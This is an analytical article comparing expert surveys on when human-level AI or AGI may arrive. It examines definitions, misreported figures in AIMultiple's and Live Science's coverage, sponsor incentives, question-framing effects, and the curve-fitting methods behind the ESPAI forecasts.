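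In 2016, the group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, which was 46 years away. In 2019, they moved that date to 2076, which was 57 years away.

The change was not statistically significant. Individual forecasts for HLMI vary so much that, in a group of 49, a few people giving very different answers the second time could shift the result by a decade or more. The data are compatible with these researchers having become more pessimistic or with their views not having changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small sample, which is plausible, but a larger sample might equally have shown no shift.

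New respondents gave an estimate of 2060, while returning respondents gave 2076 for a different, harder milestone. The 16-year gap therefore doesn't mean that returning respondents were more pessimistic. Their 2076 estimate is best compared with their own earlier answer of 2062.

#### Expected effects

Zhang and colleagues also asked what HLMI would mean for humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 27% to one that was good on balance and 2% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Müller and Bostrom's equivalent figure for an extremely bad outcome was 18%, but this was a mean rather than a median, and a minority of very worried people can raise a mean a great deal.

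### Surveys that ask about AGI but not about a year

Several recent surveys have asked researchers about AGI without asking when they expect it. The results often appear in discussions of timelines anyway.

#### The AAAI panel, 2025

A 2025 report by an AAAI panel on the future of AI research included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means using more computing power and data to train larger versions of existing systems.

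The question was about a method. A researcher in the 76% might think that current systems lack something essential, but still expect AGI in the 2030s because she thinks someone will probably discover it within ten years. A colleague who thinks scaling would work might expect AGI much later, because he thinks building enough data centres and power stations will take until 2070. Converting the 76% into a forecast would require knowing how soon people expect new methods to appear, which the question didn't cover.

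"Unlikely" also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Someone who thinks scaling has a 30% chance of producing AGI could reasonably choose that answer, yet 30% would be a striking forecast for existing methods alone. So the result doesn't conflict with the 2023 ESPAI forecast of 2047 for HLMI.

The answer may also become outdated quickly, because "current approaches" means something different each year. If a lab built AGI by combining large language models with a new training technique, researchers would probably disagree about whether scaling had been enough.

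#### O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 AI researchers whether AGI was inevitable. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% thought it was and 24% disagreed.

Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both call it inevitable. A researcher who disagrees that it's inevitable might still think AGI very likely, but believe that governments could choose to prevent it. The result is still relevant to surveys that ask for dates, because the curves researchers fit to those answers assume that AGI will arrive eventually, and many AI researchers don't take that for granted.

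People who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The survey also covered current policy, including what data companies should be allowed to train their models on. Among researchers in industry, 25% would allow training on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

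The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers, from people in more than 90 countries, did not fit the common picture of researchers preoccupied with existential risk. The team valued the answers as evidence of how researchers see the risks today, not as predictions, so it had little reason to ask for the year AGI would arrive.

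#### A survey from autumn 2026

Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI systems.

Support for a slowdown is evidence of concern, but it can't be converted into a year by which these researchers think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Some of them may think AGI is close. Others could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses caused by existing systems, or might expect AGI to be decades away and think safety research will need all of that time.

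### Which results can be compared

The table lists the surveys since 2009 that asked about timing. Where respondents gave a number of years ahead, the date is the survey year plus that number.

| Survey | Year asked | Replies | Definition | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | 21 | Passing a nine-year-old's school exams; passing a Turing test; Nobel-level research | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
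| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Etzioni | 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | Not asked |
| Walsh, AI researchers | 2017 | 200 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| Walsh, robotics researchers | 2017 | 101 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2065 |
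| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 165 | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | 2019–20 | 289 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2016 respondents | 2019 | 49 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

Müller and Bostrom's row can be compared directly with Walsh's two because the definition is the same and all three dates are medians of the years people gave. The 2076 forecast uses the ESPAI definition, so it can be compared with the ESPAI results, but cautiously because the sample is very small.

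The 2060 forecast from Zhang and colleagues' new respondents is closest in definition to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 90% forecast, but is 17 years later. Part of the gap may be because Zhang and colleagues required machines to outperform the median worker, which is stricter than being able to automate a task. Part may be because Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of the conference on human-level AI, who gave earlier dates than their other respondents.

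The table has nothing closely comparable to Baum and colleagues' three dates. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2050 is hard to compare with the others because "human-level" could mean matching a typical person at most jobs or the best people at all of them. Etzioni's poll gives a range of years instead of a 50% year, so it can only be checked for consistency with the other surveys.

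## Where does the industry figure of 2060 come from, and how do company surveys differ from academic ones?

The 2060 figure began in academic surveys. The 2016 ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and the 2022 ESPAI gave it the same chance by 2059 or 2060. Zhang and colleagues got 2060 for an easier milestone. The figure became an "industry" figure when companies that write about AI for business readers repeated these results.

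One of those companies is AIMultiple, which tests AI products and advises businesses that use them. Its much-quoted page on AGI timing covers only one company-run survey, a poll by Emerj whose median was not 2060. No other company survey of practitioners seems to have a median of 2060 either, although a little-known one could exist.

### How 2060 reached AIMultiple's page

AIMultiple first published the page in mid-2017 and has revised it ever since. The 2024 version, *When will singularity happen?*, covered five surveys. It gave 2059 for the 2022 ESPAI and 2060 for the 2016 one, and it split the answers to Emerj's poll into dates before and after 2060. The other two surveys, by Baum and colleagues and by Müller and Bostrom, gave earlier dates. The list did not yet include Zhang and colleagues' survey, the one that matches the 2060 figure exactly.

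The number was probably on the page years before that. In January 2021 a reader complained in the comments that people who expect AGI in 2060 "don't understand the flow of technology". Dilmegani, who writes the page, replied that he would be happy to live to see 2060. AI Impacts had not yet run its 2022 survey, and Zhang and colleagues had not published theirs. Of the surveys AIMultiple cites, only the 2016 ESPAI and Emerj's poll could have been the source of the 2060 figure at that point.

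AIMultiple's forecast has since moved much further than the surveys have. In 2024 it expected AGI before the end of the century. In May 2025 Dilmegani put researchers' estimate at around 2040 and entrepreneurs' at around 2030. In November 2026 he put AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s in *AGI/Singularity*, though the same article gave 2047 to 2061 as the range for most surveys.

He explains the change by contrasting earlier surveys, which gave dates closer to 2060, with recent forecasts of 2026 to 2035, "especially from entrepreneurs". Researchers' forecasts did move earlier, with the ESPAI date falling to 2047. But much of the contrast comes from comparing researchers' old answers with entrepreneurs' new ones, and some entrepreneurs were giving early dates all along. Emerj's article on the poll, for example, quoted Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, as expecting AI to exceed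 human abilities possibly as early as 2030.

### From the page to the news

The Live Science news article *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* covers a February update of the page, which then listed about 8,600 predictions. Dilmegani had written that most surveys indicated a 50% probability of AGI "between 2040 and 2061", meaning that the year by which each gave AGI a 50% chance fell in that range. Live Science instead reported that averaging the data gave a 50% probability of human-level AI arriving at some point between those years.

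That sounds like an even chance of AGI arriving between 2040 and 2061, which is a different forecast. In the 2022 ESPAI, for example, the combined probability reached 10% by 2029 and 50% only in 2059 or 2060. The probability of AGI arriving between 2040 and 2061 can therefore be little more than 40%, and is probably much lower.

The article also reported that the 2023 survey suggested AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". The survey's 50% year was 2047, which AIMultiple had misreported as 2040. Live Science added "at the latest", although a 50% year only marks when the estimated chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50%.

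Live Science wrote that in 2019 some scientists predicted AGI by 2060, "or possibly never at all". This resembles Emerj's poll, in which some people chose a date before 2060 and others chose "never", but Live Science doesn't name a survey. The article's subheading describes the new forecasts as "slashing 20 years off previous predictions", which matches the gap between 2060 and the mistaken 2040 date. AI Impacts measured a drop of 12 or 13 years.

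### Emerj's poll has no median of 2060

Emerj reported that 45% of its respondents chose a date before 2060, 34% a later one and 21% "unlikely ever". The dividing line at 2060 comes from how Emerj grouped the answers. Its second article on the same poll, *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, mentions bands of 2021 to 2035, 2036 to 2060 and 2061 to 2100.

The percentages also suggest that only 29 of the 32 researchers answered the question. With 32 replies, 45% is impossible, because 14 people would be 44% and 15 would be 47%. The only total up to 32 that gives 45%, 34% and 21% is 29, split into 13, 10 and 6. The other percentages Emerj gave for this question also fit 29 replies, so it is possible to infer how many people chose each answer.

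| Answer | Share | Replies, if 29 people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2035 | 21% | 6 |
| 2036–2060 | 24% | 7 |
| 2061–2100 | 17% | 5 |
| After 2100 | 17% | 5 |
| Likely never | 21% | 6 |

If "likely never" counts as later than any date, the middle reply is the 15th of 29, which falls between 2061 and 2100. Without the six people who gave that answer, the middle reply is the 12th of 23, which falls between 2036 and 2060. Emerj did not collect exact years, so neither range can be narrowed further.

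The respondents also seem to have had different events in mind. Emerj asked them how the singularity would come about and sorted their answers into types. Of the eight who described a gradual increase in machine intelligence, only one expected the singularity by 2060. All three who thought it would come from imitating the design of the brain expected it by then. One respondent, Andras Kornai, wrote that the singularity "has already started". Dates for a slow spread of automation and dates for a sudden leap in ability are not directly comparable.

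Even the Emerj survey is not really an industry survey. Emerj is a company, but several of the respondents it names are academics, including Robin Hanson of George Mason University and Roman Yampolskiy.

Emerj compared its results with those of Müller and Bostrom and concluded that its respondents expected the singularity sooner, but it had misread the earlier survey. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. Emerj reported this as a 90% chance that HLMI would arrive after 2075, which would leave at most a 10% chance of it arriving by then.

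### What AIMultiple changed

AIMultiple's accounts of the surveys differ from the originals in several places. It has corrected some of them since.

| Survey | AIMultiple's account | Original result | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five in the 2024 version | A majority expected the singularity before 2060 | 45% did in Emerj's poll; the ESPAI forecasts are not shares of people | Gone |
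| Müller and Bostrom | 10% of participants think AGI likely by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | Median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Corrected |
| Müller and Bostrom | 550 people answered | 170 people answered, out of 549 | Still there |
| 2016 ESPAI | Survey in May 2017; 50% chance by 2060 | Survey in May and June 2016; 50% chance by 2061 | Still there |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2068, for 99% of paid tasks | 2068 for 99% of paid tasks, and 2043 for 90% | Still there |
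| Zhang and colleagues | Half of respondents expected the milestone before 2060 | Combined forecast reaches 50% in 2060 | Still there |
| 2023 ESPAI | 2040 (May 2025 version) | 2047 | Corrected |

Turning probabilities into shares of people confuses respondents' uncertainty with disagreement among them. Suppose all 170 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The published medians would be the same. Nobody would have thought HLMI likely by 2022, but AIMultiple would still have reported that 10% of them did. Everybody would have thought it likely by 2075, but AIMultiple would have reported 90%.

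The mistaken claim that 550 people answered the survey probably goes back to Müller and Bostrom's own wording. They describe inviting "ca. 550 participants" and list the 170 replies separately. Emerj then wrote that they had asked "the 550 participants" when AGI was likely to happen, and explained that it was paraphrasing the question. In 2024 AIMultiple printed this paraphrase in quotation marks as the original question, although Müller and Bostrom had deliberately kept the term AGI out of their questionnaire. It also said that all 550 people had answered. AIMultiple probably worked from Emerj's article and did not check the paper.

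The error also inflated the total. AIMultiple advertised "1700 expert opinions" in 2024, and the sample sizes it gave for the five surveys add up to 1,693. With the correct number for Müller and Bostrom, they add up to 1,313.

The wrong date for the 2023 ESPAI was a more serious error. It was the only survey in the May 2025 version that had asked researchers for a date after ChatGPT's release. Dilmegani wrote that current surveys were predicting AGI around 2040, but he had no current survey with that result. The only surveys of researchers on his page with a median of 2040 were Müller and Bostrom's from 2012 and 2013, for HLMI, and the 2009 poll by Baum and colleagues, for passing a Turing test.

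He also attached some forecasts to the wrong year. In May 2025 he wrote that Metaculus users had predicted in 2020 that the first general AI system would arrive in 2030. But according to 80,000 Hours, the median Metaculus forecast in 2020 was still about 50 years away. Most likely the question opened in 2020, and 2030 was the forecast when he looked it up. A chart that dated the 2030 forecast to 2020 would leave out one of the largest shifts in any of these sources.

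Similarly, in November 2026 Dilmegani still wrote that Asian respondents to the 2016 ESPAI "expect AGI in 30 years". They made that forecast in 2016, so the 30 years end in 2046, not 2056.

The newest survey on the page comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Dilmegani correctly notes that its median of 2050 is conditional on AGI occurring. But he omits that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of occurring before 2100, so his readers can't work out the unconditional forecast.

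The page uses "AGI" and "singularity" as names for the same event and applies them to nearly every survey, whatever the researchers asked about. Dilmegani adds that the singularity should produce machine consciousness. The definitions of HLMI used by AI Impacts, Müller and Bostrom, and Zhang and colleagues concern what machines can do, and none mentions consciousness.

### Why averaging the surveys gives no meaningful date

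Live Science wrongly described the range of 2040 to 2061 as an average. Dilmegani does average forecasts for the chart at the top of his page. For each year, he takes a weighted average of the predictions within a category, such as surveys or prediction markets, but he doesn't explain how he chose the weights.

Averaging forecasts can be useful when they concern the same event, but these forecasts concern different ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' two dates, 2043 for automating 90% of paid tasks and 2068 for 99%, average to about 2055, but that isn't a forecast for any level of automation in between.

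The choice of definition can reverse the trend on a chart. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey produced both 2068 and 2043, depending on the definition, and Zhang and colleagues got 2060 the following year. If the chart uses 2068 for 2018, the forecast date seems to move eight years earlier, but if it uses 2043, the date seems to move 17 years later. Neither chart would show a change in anyone's opinion, because the two teams surveyed different people about different milestones.

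Weighting by the number of respondents, a common way to combine surveys, creates another problem. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI, with a 50% year of 2047, and 774 gave forecasts for full automation of labor, with a 50% year of 2116. The equal-weight average of these two years is about 2081, while the average weighted by respondents is about 2068. The 13-year difference exists only because AI Impacts assigned more people to the HLMI question.

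Averages can also make unrelated numbers look like agreement. AIMultiple dates both Emerj's poll and Zhang and colleagues' survey to 2019, and "2060" appears in its account of each. In one, 2060 is the year by which the estimated chance reaches 50%, while in the other it is the edge of a range of years offered as an answer. Someone who averaged the two would get 2060 and might think the surveys confirmed each other.

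It makes more sense to compare dates from the same question at different times, as AI Impacts does, or to list the results separately with their definitions.

### What large corporate surveys ask instead

Consulting firms survey far more people in business than Emerj did, but they mostly ask how companies are using AI now. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, from junior staff to chief executives, in May and June 2026. McKinsey asked whether their organisations were using AI, how widely, what it cost and whether it had affected earnings. Of the respondents, 44% said their organisation was scaling AI across the business, and 37% attributed at least some of its operating profit to AI.

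The key findings include no date for AGI. Their longest forecast is for the coming year, in which 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total employment.

Forecasts over such a short period are easy to check. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected a reduction, about double the share who reported one a year later. This is a reason for caution about the new 39%, though it isn't a strict test of accuracy because the two surveys may have reached different people.

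KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026) also covers business leaders' AI budgets, expected returns, hiring and security. It reports no question about AGI. The most distant forecast it reports is for the next two to three years, when 44% of leaders expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to lead specific projects with human team members.

KPMG doesn't give the number of leaders who took part, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. The share who agreed that new companies built around AI were taking market share in their industry rose from 14% to 76% in one quarter. Opinion may have changed that fast, but a change in the question's wording or in the people surveyed could produce the same jump.

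Neither survey could therefore have supplied an industry median for AGI. Even if McKinsey or KPMG had asked when AGI would arrive, the answers would have shown only what managers and employees believe. Knowing what AI does for a company's customer service or software teams gives them little basis for judging when it will be able to do everything else.

### How the methods differ

The company and academic surveys differ mainly in how much an outsider can check, starting with who was invited. AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at particular conferences, and anyone can look up those authors. Emerj does not explain how it found its 32 researchers, which matters a lot because three or four different people could have moved the median of such a small poll into another band.

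Academic surveys don't always have a neutral list either. Müller and Bostrom relied heavily on people from their own conferences, but they reported the invitations, replies and dates for each group separately. A reader who distrusts the conference groups can look at the 100 most cited authors alone, whose median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

The academic teams also asked for probabilities, which Emerj did not. Someone who thought the singularity had a 40% chance of arriving by 2060 and someone who thought it had no chance could both have chosen a later band, and Emerj would have counted them the same way. Emerj's question also left more room for interpretation, because respondents had to decide what "profound consequences" for society would be. Zhang and colleagues specified a percentage of tasks and a type of worker to compare machines with.

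AI Impacts releases its respondents' anonymised answers, and Zhang and colleagues published their analysis plan. Emerj published charts, percentages and selected comments with the respondents' names. AIMultiple offers a free download of the summary data behind its charts, which contains 274 data points for its "10,000 predictions". Only paying subscribers can get more detailed data.

The companies' articles also don't go through outside review. At AIMultiple, at least three people read each piece of research: the analyst who wrote it, the researcher who runs the technical tests in that area and the principal analyst who finalises it. The principal analyst is Dilmegani himself. They would have had to open Müller and Bostrom's paper to learn that only 170 people had replied to the survey.

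In the comments, readers have caught some of the page's errors. The page listed 2040 as the prediction of Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. In November 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston had apparently been joking, and quoted him as saying "with a knife at my throat, I would say 20 years". Dilmegani agreed that AIMultiple should have read the source more carefully. Five years later, the page still lists 2040, with a note that Winston found the date hard to estimate.

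Journal review might have caught mistakes like these, but it is slow. The 2023 ESPAI took two years to reach a journal, while AIMultiple can correct a page in an afternoon. AIMultiple has corrected Müller and Bostrom's probabilities and the 2023 ESPAI date on its page, but this doesn't correct articles that had already quoted the old version. Live Science, for example, based its 2040 figure on the page before Dilmegani changed it.

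### What the sponsors stand to gain

AIMultiple acknowledges a conflict of interest in *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis*, because technology vendors will pay for favourable coverage while buyers want objective information. Leading AI labs and software companies pay to subscribe to its testing services, and it also earns money from consulting and from research for investors. AIMultiple discloses which subscribers appear in an article and doesn't let them contribute to its research, but it lists their products first when it has no performance data for ranking products.

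The page's errors go in both directions, so haste explains them better than favouritism towards AI companies, which could benefit from a page that makes AGI look close. Giving 2040 for the 2023 ESPAI made researchers seem to expect AGI sooner than they did, while choosing 2068 over 2043 from Gruetzemacher and colleagues made them seem to expect it later.

AIMultiple also gains from being quoted, because links from other sites help a page rank higher in search results. Dilmegani ends the page with a ready-made citation and a reminder that copying the version with a link "preserves the backlink". A large number of predictions and a single date are easier to quote than eleven surveys, each with its own definition.

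Emerj sells media services to companies that offer AI products, so it too has reason to want business readers interested in AI. There is no sign that this affected its poll. Emerj reported the 21% who chose "never", printed Roger Schank's remark that "the singularity is nonsense", and warned that sceptics might have been less likely to reply.

McKinsey and KPMG advise clients on AI. KPMG called AI investment "recession-proof" because 67% of leaders told it that AI would remain a top priority in a recession, though a real recession could change those intentions. McKinsey reported that the share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI had not grown in a year, a less convenient result for its advisory business.

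AI Impacts' funders have a stake in the results too, because they also support AI safety work, which looks more urgent if researchers expect powerful AI soon. A team that relied on them could lean towards earlier dates without being dishonest, for example in choosing which result to publish first.

AI Impacts has replied that money for such surveys has been easy to find, which is only partly reassuring. If the available funders share an outlook, a team with several to choose from may still have reason to please them all.

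Grace also argues that it would be strange to spend roughly $100,000 on a representative sample and then distort the results for the funders. She concedes that the payments might make sense for a team that only wanted to look unbiased, but writes that her team doesn't make decisions that way.

The published results give her some support. AI Impacts published the results of both its 2016 and 2022 surveys, which put HLMI at about 2060, hardly an alarming date. But its first report on the 2022 survey left out the much later date for full automation of labor, although it warned that the overall timeline was probably longer. People who still suspect a slant can analyse the 2023 answers themselves, as Adamczewski did. Emerj hasn't published the individual replies to its poll, so nobody can do the same with those.

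## How much do the wording and the arithmetic change the date?

Two surveys may give different dates because they reached different people. Within the 2023 ESPAI, however, AI Impacts assigned the versions of each question at random, so a big gap between the groups' answers must come from the questions. Depending on the version, the 50% year for machines that can do everything people do ranges from 2040 to 2116. The result also changes with how researchers combine the answers.

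### Tasks and occupations

The largest gap is between the question about tasks (HLMI) and the question about occupations (FAOL). In 2023 their 50% years were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was about 75 years in 2016 and more than 100 in 2022.

The gap is already there before anyone fits a curve. These are the median answers that people typed in 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
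|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The two dates should be close, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. FAOL could even come first, since people do many tasks that belong to no occupation, and the FAOL definition only requires that suitable machines "could be built". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* called the two questions "logically similar", but its respondents also put FAOL decades later.

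Some forecasts for single jobs and tasks are just as hard to reconcile with the HLMI date. In 2023, the 50% years for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the one for HLMI, although HLMI includes everything they do. The 50% year for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was also later.

People asked about "every task" may therefore not be thinking of the hardest ones. If so, they would give a date later than 2047 after going through some difficult examples. But a vivid example may instead make people too pessimistic, in which case the general question gets the better answer. The survey can't show which is right.

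### Why the two dates might differ

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they mention several differences between the questions.

The questions people answered just before FAOL may have pushed their dates later. They had been asked about several individual jobs, ending with one they picked themselves as likely to be among the last to become automatable. The most common picks were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). By the time they reached FAOL, they had already given a date for a difficult job, and they couldn't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs than for that one.

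The forecasts for the last occupation and for FAOL also moved together. Among people who got fixed-probabilities questions, the average wait for the last occupation fell by about 32 years between 2022 and 2023, once the most extreme answers were removed. The wait for FAOL fell by about 38 years and the wait for HLMI by only 12. This pattern is consistent with people basing their FAOL date on the job they had just named, since the HLMI group did not have to name one.

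Another difference is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for a war or an economic collapse that stops research. But the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap. The median chance of HLMI was 50% within 40 years, while the median chance of FAOL was 10% within 50 years. If both questions describe the same event and only disruption separates the answers, disruption would have to prevent the event at least 80% of the time, and a typical AI researcher is unlikely to expect that.

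The respondents may also have understood the two milestones differently. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, and AI Impacts (2022) asked how likely it was that this "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. The definition includes an instruction to think about feasibility, but anyone who read it quickly could have pictured a world in which nobody has a job, which might take much longer.

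Even careful readers can make this mistake, as Sarma and colleagues did. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that FAOL should come only slightly later than HLMI, and suggests that high initial costs or legal constraints could cause some delay. Neither should matter under the official definitions, because both milestones already require machines to be cheaper than people, and a law against robot surgeons would affect whether hospitals use them, not whether anyone could build them.

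Finally, some respondents may think that a job is more than a collection of tasks. A manager, for example, has to notice which tasks need doing and take responsibility when they go wrong. A respondent could count these as tasks too, but one who doesn't would have a good reason to put FAOL later than HLMI.

AI Impacts could test some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could ask some people about FAOL without first asking about jobs, and give others the instruction about undisrupted science. Grace and colleagues report no such test for 2022 or 2023.

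### Asking for a year or for a probability

The second large effect comes from the choice between fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions. In 2023, 875 people answered the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Another 837 answered the fixed-years question, and their forecast reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get the survey's best-known result, 24 years, or 2047. The 17-year gap between the groups is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for such effects.

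The difference is even larger in the answers people typed. When AI Impacts asked one group for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median reply was 20, or 2043. When it asked the other group for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median reply was 30%. That group's median reached 50% for 40 years ahead, or 2063.

So the 2023 survey can still produce a date in the 2060s, even though people usually cite it as evidence that researchers had moved away from 2060. Estimates did get shorter, since even the fixed-years group's 34 years in 2023 is less than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

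The effect also appears with nearer milestones. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. In the fixed-years group, the median chance that machines could do this job by 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance, so the first group's median answer would have been among the most sceptical in the second.

Earlier surveys found the same pattern. In 2016, people asked fixed-probabilities questions gave waits for HLMI that were about 29% shorter, after adjusting for factors such as where they had studied. Zhang and colleagues reported that the waits were 57% shorter in their 2019 survey, but they seem to have misread their own result. Their statistical model used the logarithm of the wait, so its estimate of −0.57 means that the waits were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also ask anyone who cites the result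 to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of things they tested. The 2019 result alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in several surveys.

Nobody has established why the effect occurs, but the years in the question may influence people's answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these cover the plausible range and spread their probabilities across it. Other questions in the survey go up to 50 years, but the 2016 questionnaire used 40 for HLMI by mistake, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would match.

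Sceptics may also find it easier to express their doubts with fixed years, because they can enter 0% for all three dates. With fixed probabilities, they have to give a year for a 90% chance or type something like "never", though it isn't obvious from the question that they can.

A few respondents seem to have thought that their three probabilities had to add up to 100%. They don't, because the chance of HLMI within 40 years includes the chance that it arrives within 10. Across all the timing questions, AI Impacts removed 117 such answers from 67 people, but only if the person had also given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible, in another answer. People who made only the first mistake stayed in the data, with probabilities that were too low and a fitted date that was too late. This probably affected too few people to explain much of a 17-year gap.

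Psychologists had documented differences between the two kinds of question before 2016, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance on which gives more accurate forecasts. The 2016 team therefore averaged the two, and later rounds have done the same. Equal weighting is reasonable when it isn't known which kind is more accurate, but if one does produce better forecasts, averaging them with the other's makes them worse.

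### How three answers become a curve

To combine the two kinds of answer, AI Impacts first fits a gamma curve to each person's three points, choosing the curve that comes closest to them. For example, a respondent called Dana might give the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, which are a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma distribution makes the likelihood of arrival at time *t* proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* controls the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches or compresses it in time. The probability of arrival by a given year is the total likelihood up to that point.

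A computer tries different values of *k* and *θ*. For each pair, it takes the gap between Dana's probability and the curve's at each of the three points, squares the gaps and adds them up. It keeps the pair with the smallest total. For Dana, a *k* of about 1.5 and a *θ* of about 17 years fit well, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. The last figure is slightly below the 90% she gave.

Dana's curve gives probabilities for years she wasn't asked about. For example, it gives about an 81% chance of HLMI by 2063, while the median answer for that year in the fixed-years group was 50%.

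AI Impacts repeats this for every respondent and then averages everyone's probabilities for each year to get the combined forecast.

Averaging the years instead would give absurd results. When someone typed "never" in 2023, AI Impacts entered 100 million years. The mean answer to the question about a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce a mean that large. When AI Impacts averages probabilities, each "never" adds zero to the total for every year that matters, whether it is entered as 100 million years or a billion.

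But people who give very low probabilities can hold the average down for a long time. Using the original method, Adamczewski found that the combined FAOL forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The date is so late because enough researchers gave extremely distant dates to keep the average below 80% until then, not because researchers have views about the 29th century.

Adamczewski also found a problem with how the fit is measured. Squaring the gaps gives a change from 50% to 55% the same weight as a change from 94% to 99%, although the second cuts the chance of a longer wait from 6% to 1%. As a result, the fitted curve sometimes matches two of a person's answers and barely reflects the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

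He estimates that more than 15% of the curves fit extremely poorly. He suggests a different measure, log loss, which penalises errors more heavily near 0% or 100%. Using it improves the worst individual curves but hardly changes the combined one, probably because most people's answers fit a gamma curve reasonably well.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024, Adamczewski proposed four changes to how AI Impacts analyses and presents the survey. He rated how much each one matters and how confident he was that it was an improvement.

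| Change | Effect | His confidence that it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Show how widely the individual forecasts vary | High, on how people understand the results | Very high |
| Pool the HLMI and FAOL answers | High, on how people understand the results | Moderate |
| Combine the curves with a median instead of a mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Use flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

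With all the changes that affect the numbers, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The table compares these dates with those from his rerun of the original method, where the 50% year for FAOL is 2110 instead of the published 2116.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
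| HLMI and FAOL pooled, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

#### Flexible curves

Adamczewski's flexible curves pass exactly through all three of a person's answers. He developed them for his own forecasting software and keeps the full mathematics private, but his results don't depend on them. He tried several standard families of curves, and none changed the combined forecast much. The fitted curves are public, so other researchers can reproduce his results.

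#### The median instead of the mean

For each year, Adamczewski takes the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the average. One advantage is that taking the median year for each probability would give the same curve.

This change has little effect on the 50% year when he analyses HLMI and FAOL separately, but a larger effect on the years before and after it. In the early years, most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. In later years, the remaining sceptics pull the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve. Zhang and colleagues also got a steeper curve from a median-based method in 2019.

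The pooled forecast takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, while the original HLMI forecast takes 79. The median curve is steep because it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle one, not because researchers were more certain than AI Impacts had reported. Adamczewski used the same answers and added a second question, on which people disagreed even more. For 2080 and 2100, many people in the FAOL group gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near 100%.

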